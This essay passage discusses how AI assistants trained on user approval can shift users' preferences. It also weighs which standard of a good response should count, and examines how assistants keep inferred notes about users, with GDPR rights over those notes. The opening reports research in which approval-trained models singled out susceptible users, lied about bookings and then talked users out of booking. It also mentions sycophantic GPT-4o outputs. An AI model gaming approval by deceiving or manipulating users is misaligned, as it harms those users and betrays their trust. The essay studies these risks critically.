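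Two remedies had mixed results. Safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, though they improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. For the bookings, this filtering stopped the model from lying, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

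These results show that a model trained on approval can find a small group of susceptible users without anyone directing it to. They are weaker evidence for the toy example's prediction about long horizons. Most of the conversations lasted one or two exchanges, and extending training to as many as ten steps did not clearly increase harm, possibly because the training was unstable. The users were simulated, and the model mostly exploited weaknesses they already had. The pattern recurred in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but all of the models tested are old and small by current standards.

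### Do conversations change what people want?

Later trials with people tested whether conversations change preferences. None of the trials below trained a model on its participants' reactions, so they don't show whether such training would lead a model to produce these changes.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a chatbot or with a stranger. They then randomly assigned each person to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the chatbot chose a chatbot for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. The effect held for people who had originally preferred a human.

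The paper also includes new results from the 28-day ChatGPT trial described earlier. The share of participants who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (They could choose both.) The change depended on what they had talked about:

| Assigned topics | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after |
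|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Open | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, the conversations probably caused the difference. Participants whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were also more likely to prefer AI afterwards, but people who were already warming to the chatbot may have led it to validate them more. The researchers recorded only stated preferences, not whom participants later turned to.

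An assistant can also change the standard by which people judge its alternatives. In one experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who had just talked to a sycophantic assistant expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them. In the three-week trial, participants with the neutral assistant felt better understood by other people than by the assistant, by an average of 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points for those with the sycophantic one. The smaller gap statistically accounted for 41% of the fall in the sycophantic group's satisfaction with their social lives. Those assistants kept no memory between conversations, so the effect didn't require personalisation.

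### Which influence is illegitimate?

The formal model alone can't distinguish good influence from bad. Bob's numbers would also fit a case where he dislikes a demanding novelist's first book but loves the later ones. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence look desirable. Whether the influence is good must therefore depend partly on how the change came about.

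Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish permissible preference change from manipulation and stress that people have preferences about how their own preferences change. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) separates people who learn what they wanted all along from people whose values change. An assistant can try to help the first group by estimating what they would want if better informed. For the second group, even fully informed preferences change, so the assistant has no fixed target.

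One possible test is whether Ana would accept a change in her preferences if she knew how the assistant had caused it. Teaching usually passes this test. Suppose the assistant explains how editors read an opening page, and she starts to want comments on structure. She can check the explanation against published essays, and she would keep the new taste if the assistant disappeared. She might have refused such comments in January, so an early objection doesn't make influence illegitimate. Later approval doesn't make it legitimate either, since Bob also approves after his conversion.

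The effect of persuasion depends on the method. A sound argument still works after the assistant explains why it chose that method, but pressure often stops working. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports that appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects on people's behaviour, even when the tasks were comparable. Some effects lasted until a follow-up a week later, and people who were exposed repeatedly recovered less. Mitchell and colleagues warn that persuasion spread thinly over many sessions is harder to detect than persuasion within one.

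Evidence is mixed on whether a user model makes an assistant more persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues cite one study in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more influential, and another in which personalising political arguments mattered little compared with factors such as model size. They also cite evidence that people follow moral advice less often when it is badly justified, so users do not accept everything an assistant tells them.

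Habits are harder to judge by this test because they form through repetition, not reasons. If Ana now opens the assistant before rereading her own draft only because she has done so many times, she might object. But if she had asked for a daily reminder because she wanted to write every morning, repetition would be building a habit she chose. For habits, whether she agreed to the process matters more than whether anyone gave her an argument.

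The clearest case of bad influence is dependence that grows without any matching benefit. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants' sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 1.9 points a week on a scale of 100, while their sense that the model understood them fell by 1.7. A good teacher makes a pupil need fewer lessons, but this pattern suggests a growing need. Still, some reliance is harmless, such as relying on a spell checker.

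The change in preference that Shi and colleagues found falls between teaching and dependence. Participants rated the chatbot as more supportive and less judgemental than they had expected, so their preference changed partly because they learned from experience. Few people would call that manipulation. Yet someone who reasonably chooses the chatbot every week may see less of their friends after a year, and might have objected if they had foreseen it.

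### If all useful advice changes preferences

A critic of this concern can reply that useful advice always changes what people want. If forty comments didn't change Ana's taste in essays at all, they were probably not very good. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools deliberately cultivate fairness and self-control, and that public health campaigns try to make people want fewer cigarettes. Carroll and colleagues accept that beneficial influence may be the main purpose of a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot.

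The reply refutes any demand that an assistant leave its users' preferences alone, but it doesn't justify rewarding the assistant for changing them. A writing teacher paid according to how pleased pupils were with their own work could earn more by lowering the pupils' standards than by improving their essays. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls the result "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives become part of what its users want, and the system then appears only to serve them.

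Krueger and colleagues distinguish an assistant with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. The first still lets people change their minds because of good arguments or evidence, while the second would try to prevent even that. Developers would generally want the first, but the eight definitions show how hard that is to write down as a training objective.

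When a user's preference has already changed, the assistant has to decide whether to follow the new one. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that this requires understanding the mechanism behind the change. Giving more weight to recent judgements makes sense when the user's view has become more settled, but not when the assistant produced the new view by flattery, even if the recent judgements are consistent.

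The assistant could also ask Ana in January which changes she would welcome. If she says she wants to learn to take criticism, the assistant has a reason to keep offering it through the first weeks, when she rates it poorly. Carroll and colleagues list as a limitation that their model can't directly express such a wish about one's own future preferences. The assistant would still need to review her answer on a set date. Otherwise her January answer would lock in her preferences much as Charlie's chatbot locked in his.

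## Whose judgement of a good response should count

Suppose Ana did answer the assistant's question in January, and asked for criticism because she wants magazines to publish her essays. By March the assistant has also learned that she enjoys praise, and that criticism discourages her even when the assistant words it kindly. After the last critical comment, she left her draft alone for two weeks. Now she sends another draft with a gap in its argument, and the assistant has to decide what to say about the gap.

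Another hundred exchanges might only confirm these facts. The assistant also needs a standard for what counts as a suitable response, and the four main candidates give different advice:

| Standard | Main evidence | Advice for this draft |
|---|---|---|
| What Ana reacts well to | Thanks, ratings, return visits | Praise the draft and leave out the gap |
| What she has asked for or would endorse on reflection | Her request in January, her later judgements | Point out the gap |
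| What benefits her | Whether she keeps writing, improves and gets published | It depends on how badly criticism discourages her |
| What the assistant's role requires | Shared norms about what a good assistant does | Make sure she can find out about the gap, and help her decide what to do about it |

### Ana's reactions and Ana's request

There is a good case for following Ana's reactions. They are current, they take her no effort, and nobody else has to judge how she should live. Her request in January was partly a guess, because she may have imagined that criticism would motivate her. If a diner orders the hottest curry and finds she can't eat it, a good waiter won't bring another just because she ordered the first.

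But Ana's reactions don't show what she thinks of those reactions. In a 1971 paper, *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do or have something, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires. His example is an addict who wants a drug but also wants that craving not to control what he does. Ana's case is milder but similar. She enjoys praise, but her request expresses a wish that this enjoyment not decide which comments she gets. An assistant that learns only from her thanks treats her as what Frankfurt called a "wanton", someone who doesn't care which of their desires they act on.

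Her request has a weakness too. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is just another desire, and that Frankfurt hadn't explained why it should have more authority than the others. Ana may want criticism only because a teacher once told her that real writers can take it. Watson appealed instead to what people value, meaning what they judge worth pursuing. So the assistant has a practical reason to record why Ana wants criticism. If it records that she wants criticism in order to get published, it can reconsider the note when she gives up on publishing.

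Even a considered change of mind can mislead the assistant. Suppose three magazines reject Ana's essays, and in June she says that she never really cared about publishing and would like only encouragement. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) calls preferences that people form because they can't get what they wanted "adaptive preferences". Elster distinguishes them from deliberately adjusting one's wishes to what is possible, and from learning through experience that one doesn't like something. One sign of an adaptive preference is that it reverses when the option becomes available again. The assistant could ask Ana whether she would be glad if a magazine accepted one of her essays tomorrow. If she says yes, she probably still cares about publishing, though she might reasonably think it no longer worth the effort.

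### Would a better-informed Ana want criticism?

The third standard is what benefits Ana, whatever she likes or asks for. One way to define benefit without imposing someone else's values is to ask what she would want if she knew more. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton imagines a traveller, Lonnie, who feels miserable and longs for milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated, and milk is hard to digest in that state. A version of Lonnie who fully understood his condition would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. On Railton's account, a person's good is what such an informed version of them would want them to want in their actual situation.

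The last few words matter for Ana. An informed Ana might not mind criticism at all, but she would be choosing for the actual Ana, who stops writing when she receives it. Suppose criticism raises a finished essay's chance of acceptance from 20% to 30%, but Ana finishes 90% of her drafts when she gets praise and only 50% when she gets criticism. Her chance of publishing an essay from a given draft is then

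with praise: 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%

with criticism: 0.5 × 0.3 = 15%

The informed Ana might therefore recommend the praise that the actual Ana asked the assistant not to give. If she finished 70% of her drafts after criticism, her chance would be 21% and the informed Ana would recommend criticism instead. The two options are equal when she finishes 60%. The calculation also leaves out anything she learns for later essays, and including it would favour criticism.

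Nobody can ask the informed Ana, so the assistant has to estimate what she would say. The well-being trials described earlier lasted weeks and measured averages over many people. Philosophers have also questioned whether a single informed viewpoint exists. David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued in the 1990s that knowing what a life is like may require living it, and that living it can change how a person judges the alternatives.

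Adding up Ana's preferences over time wouldn't avoid the problem. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* considers treating a person as a series of past, present and future selves and combining their preferences. Someone would then have to decide how much weight to give Ana's preferences in January relative to those in June. The method also ignores whatever makes her one person, able to make a plan in January and carry it out in June.

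### What a good assistant would do

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors argue that a general-purpose assistant should instead aim to meet the standards of a good assistant, and use the user's preferences as information about how to do that. They argue that existing training already works this way to some extent, because paid annotators who compare responses usually judge which one is more helpful or truthful, not which one they would enjoy more.

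In their view, a good assistant admits uncertainty about what a person wants and is cautious about applying a preference from one context to another. When it sees that no option is clearly best, it helps the person make an informed choice instead of choosing for them. It puts a person's underlying values ahead of a passing request when the two conflict, and lets those values change without manipulating them. It also considers other people, so it might refuse to help an angry user harm someone.

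By this standard, an assistant that praises Ana's draft and hides the gap fails her, even if she is pleased. But it can wait to describe the gap. It could tell her that the draft isn't ready to submit and ask whether she wants to hear the main problem now or after she has finished writing. That would still honor her request while taking her discouragement seriously. If she abandoned most of her unfinished drafts after early criticism, waiting might also help her publish more.

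The weakness of the role standard is that someone has to define the role. An editor, a friend and a writing coach owe Ana different things, and a company could call its product a companion and decide that a companion's role includes flattery. Zhi-Xuan and her co-authors accept that they can't settle the norms themselves and want the people affected to agree on them. In practice, however, the companies that build assistants write most of the rules.

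### The argument over paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for their own good without their agreement. A defence of a paternalistic assistant needs three premises:

1. People's reactions and requests sometimes work against their own good.
2. The assistant, or the company that trains it, can tell when this is happening.
3. When it can tell, it may act on its own judgement without asking.

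The shopping trial described earlier is good evidence for the first premise, since customers rated one assistant well and then regretted their purchases. The second premise is much weaker. The assistant has seen forty of Ana's drafts, but she knows why she writes, how much a rejection hurts and what else is happening in her life. The company also earns money from her use of the assistant, so it isn't a neutral judge of how much use is good for her.

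In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill rejected the third premise, arguing that a person's own good doesn't justify forcing them to do something. He allowed one kind of exception. If someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge without knowing the danger, and there is no time to warn them, a passer-by may pull them back, because they don't want to fall into the river. If there is time, a warning is usually enough. An assistant that tells Ana about the gap is warning her in this way, and she can still submit the essay anyway.

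Hiding the gap to protect Ana's feelings would be paternalistic, because the assistant would be overruling her request for the sake of what it thinks is good for her. An assistant can be paternalistic by being too kind, although people usually accuse it of paternalism when it lectures them or refuses to help. If the calculation above is right and criticism reduces Ana's chances, the assistant can show her the calculation and let her change her request.

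A defender of paternalism can correctly reply that the assistant can't be neutral, since any default will influence Ana. But she can see and change an open default, whereas she can't object to a secret decision to go easy on her.

Ana's January request also raises a harder problem, because she may later ask the assistant to ignore it. Ulysses told his crew to tie him to the mast while he listened to the Sirens, and to ignore his pleas for release. But he knew what the danger was and roughly how long it would last, whereas Ana set no end date and made her request before she knew how criticism would affect her. If she withdraws it during a bad afternoon, the assistant should stop criticising her and ask again a few days later. It should continue against her current wishes only if she clearly told it to beforehand, and even then only for a limited time.

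These arguments suggest using each standard for a different part of the decision. The assistant's role sets a minimum, which is not to mislead Ana about her draft. Above that minimum, her considered request decides what she gets. Her reactions help with wording and timing, and evidence about what benefits her gives the assistant a reason to raise the question again. Someone who puts welfare above autonomy would give that evidence more weight, especially if Ana's discouragement became serious distress.

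### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they want

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and the company uses it in training. It lists five things to consider when helping someone: their immediate desires, final goals, unstated standards for a response, autonomy, and well-being. Well-being includes long-term flourishing, so the constitution draws on all four standards. It asks the model to balance them but gives no formula for doing so.

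Anthropic is more specific about engagement. In its constitution for Claude, it says technology can easily serve people's short-term interests to their long-term detriment, and it doesn't want Claude to do this. It wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because Claude adds something to their lives and not because they feel compelled to. It accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. Ana has said so, which is a reason to give her criticism. Anthropic also calls flattery corrosive, and paternalism and moralising disrespectful.

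OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes these values as a guide for situations that instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI explains as helping people pursue what matters to them. The other values are harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new subsection covers how memories and earlier conversations should inform a model's view of what someone wants.

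OpenAI's earlier statement, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, also commits the company to optimising responses for users' benefit and not for revenue. It says that OpenAI doesn't train its models to choose which instructions to obey according to the company's own view of what is good for society, because that would put OpenAI in the position of judging morality very broadly. This resembles the objection to paternalism, applied to society as a whole.

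Both companies therefore reject short-term satisfaction as the goal. OpenAI starts from what the user intends, while Anthropic more explicitly considers the user's flourishing as well. Since Ana has asked for criticism, both approaches seem to support telling her about the gap, but they offer less guidance on her discouragement. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar in philosophy to the old one and complains that many of its new examples teach little about difficult cases because their answers are obvious.

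Such documents describe what a company is aiming for. Anthropic warns in its own that Claude's behaviour may not always match it. OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy in April 2025, when the company released the GPT-4o update that flattered users. Outsiders can hold a company to a written standard, but the company also has to make sure the rewards it uses in training agree with that standard.

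### Who writes the notes about a user?

Whichever standard an assistant follows, it relies on its user model to apply it. If Ana is wrongly described in the notes as wanting praise, an assistant that tries to honour her wishes will still praise her. So it matters who writes the notes and whether Ana can correct them.

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries that ChatGPT had saved. They recruited 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who used their legal right of access to obtain their ChatGPT data and donated it. The entries came from 1,058 conversations with 65 of these users.

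Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed a message that explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, store or forget something. The researchers identified these requests by words such as "remember" and "note that", and counted the other 96% of entries as initiated by ChatGPT. OpenAI's documentation says that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked. But if Ana had written "I want criticism from now on", the researchers would have counted the resulting note as initiated by ChatGPT, although she might well have expected it to remember. The 96% therefore includes some notes that users would have wanted.

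A larger study, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), found almost the same share. Over 95% of entries from 1,057 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan had no explicit request behind them. Zaman and Hoque searched for such requests in several languages and allowed for spelling mistakes, so misspelled requests that the search missed are unlikely to explain the result.

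In the study by Dash and colleagues, 52% of entries described something psychological. Of these, 73% recorded desires, a category that includes preferences and goals, so about 38% of all entries were at least partly about what the user wanted. Emotions appeared in 14% of the psychological entries, and one entry recorded a fear of failure in career decisions. The researchers also classed 28% of all entries as containing personal data and 7% as containing especially sensitive data, most often about health. OpenAI says that it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asks. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify the entries, and it agreed with human annotators on 74% of a sample for personal data and 93% for psychological content.

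Most entries had some basis in what people wrote. GPT-4o judged that 77% of entries restated or summarised what the user had said, 14% followed logically from it, 5% had weak support and 4% had none. Some of the last group came from files that GPT-4o couldn't see. The researchers also report that 84% were directly grounded in users' words, but this figure is less informative because it measures how many of an entry's words also appear somewhere in the user's history. "Ana likes criticism" and "Ana dislikes criticism" would score almost the same.

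These 65 people had about 32 entries each, so the average user had about three with weak or no support. One person asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. That guess is probably right, and harmless if wrong. But a system that reasons the same way could turn Ana's request for a gentler comment on one draft into "prefers encouragement", and that note would affect every later comment. Zaman and Hoque found a more serious version of this problem in health, where ChatGPT's memory turned temporary symptoms into lasting diagnoses.

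Press coverage in October 2026 made the study widely known but sometimes exaggerated it. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) points out that the findings don't show that users lacked controls or that OpenAI broke the law. The entries came from ChatGPT's saved memories. The system that OpenAI introduced in June 2026 relies more on notes that it writes in the background, so the share of entries that users explicitly request may now be even lower.

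### Legal rights over an inferred preference

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. This can include other people's opinions. In a 2017 case about an exam script, the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments were the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, "Ana prefers praise" is her data although she never typed it. The GDPR gives her several rights over such a note, all with limits:

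| Right | What Ana can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Get a copy of the note and find out how the company uses it | A vector of 256 numbers would tell her little |
| Correction | Have inaccurate data put right | It is unclear when an inference about taste is inaccurate |
| Deletion | Have the note removed in certain circumstances, such as when she withdraws her consent | The system may infer it again from her old chats |
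| Objection | Ask the company to stop using the note, if the company's legal basis is its own legitimate interests | The company can refuse if it has compelling grounds |
| Portability | Take her data to another assistant | This covers data she provided, so probably not what the company inferred |

Whether a user can use the right to correction to change a stored preference depends on which of the four standards defines a preference. "Ana thanks the assistant after praise" is accurate. "Ana prefers praise" is accurate if a preference is whatever she reacts well to, but not if it is what she would endorse. A developer could avoid much of this dispute by storing only the observation.

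A company can process ordinary personal data without consent if it has another legal ground, such as a contract with the user or its own legitimate interests. For sensitive data, such as health data, it generally needs explicit consent or one of a few narrow exceptions. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that this stricter rule also covers data that reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly.

California's privacy law expressly counts inferences about a consumer's preferences and psychological trends as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile. But its right to deletion applies to information a business collected from the consumer, so it may not cover inferences the business made itself.

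### If few people look

Even with all these controls, most mistaken notes can stay in place, because people have to find a note before they can correct it. Only 25 of the 80 participants had ever explicitly asked ChatGPT to change its memory. This doesn't show how many opened the memory page, but people rate responses so rarely that they seem unlikely to check the page regularly. Silent inference has an advantage here because it also helps people who never visit a settings page.

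Rights can be valuable even when few people use them. Dash and colleagues could study ChatGPT's memory only because 80 people requested their data, and their findings concern everyone whose assistant keeps such notes. But only Ana, not an audit of this kind, can tell a company that its note about her is wrong, and she is more likely to do so if the assistant shows her the note without being asked.

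An assistant could ask before saving any note that goes beyond what the user said. In this study, 23% of entries, or about seven of the 32 per person, weren't statements or summaries of the user's own words. Answering seven questions over months of use would be a small burden compared with confirming all 32 entries. The assistant could also mention a note when it first acts on it, for example by telling Ana that it started with the draft's strengths because she seemed to like that last time. She could then correct the note in one sentence.

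Users can also limit what a system infers by changing what they write. Dash and colleagues built a tool that predicts what ChatGPT would remember from a message and suggests a less personal wording. For example, it replaces "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" with a question about strategies for quitting. In a test on about 36 messages, almost all the reworded versions revealed less, and human annotators judged that around nine in ten were still useful. Rewording suits questions that have the same answer for everyone. If Ana asked only what makes an opening weak in general, she would keep her privacy, but the assistant would learn nothing about her or her essay.

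User control also has risks. After a bad rejection, Ana might delete the note saying she asked for criticism and regret it a week later. The assistant should respect the deletion, because the note is about what she wants, but it could tell her what will change and offer to restore the note later. Her control shouldn't extend to the assistant's assessment of her work. If she adds a note saying her arguments have no gaps, the assistant should treat it as her opinion.

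For Ana, the assistant could keep two notes and label the source of each. The first would record that she asked for criticism in January because she wants to publish. The second would record that she often says thanks after praise and sometimes stops writing after criticism. Only the first is an instruction, but the assistant could use the second to decide how and when to criticise, and could show her both notes when it asks whether she still wants criticism.
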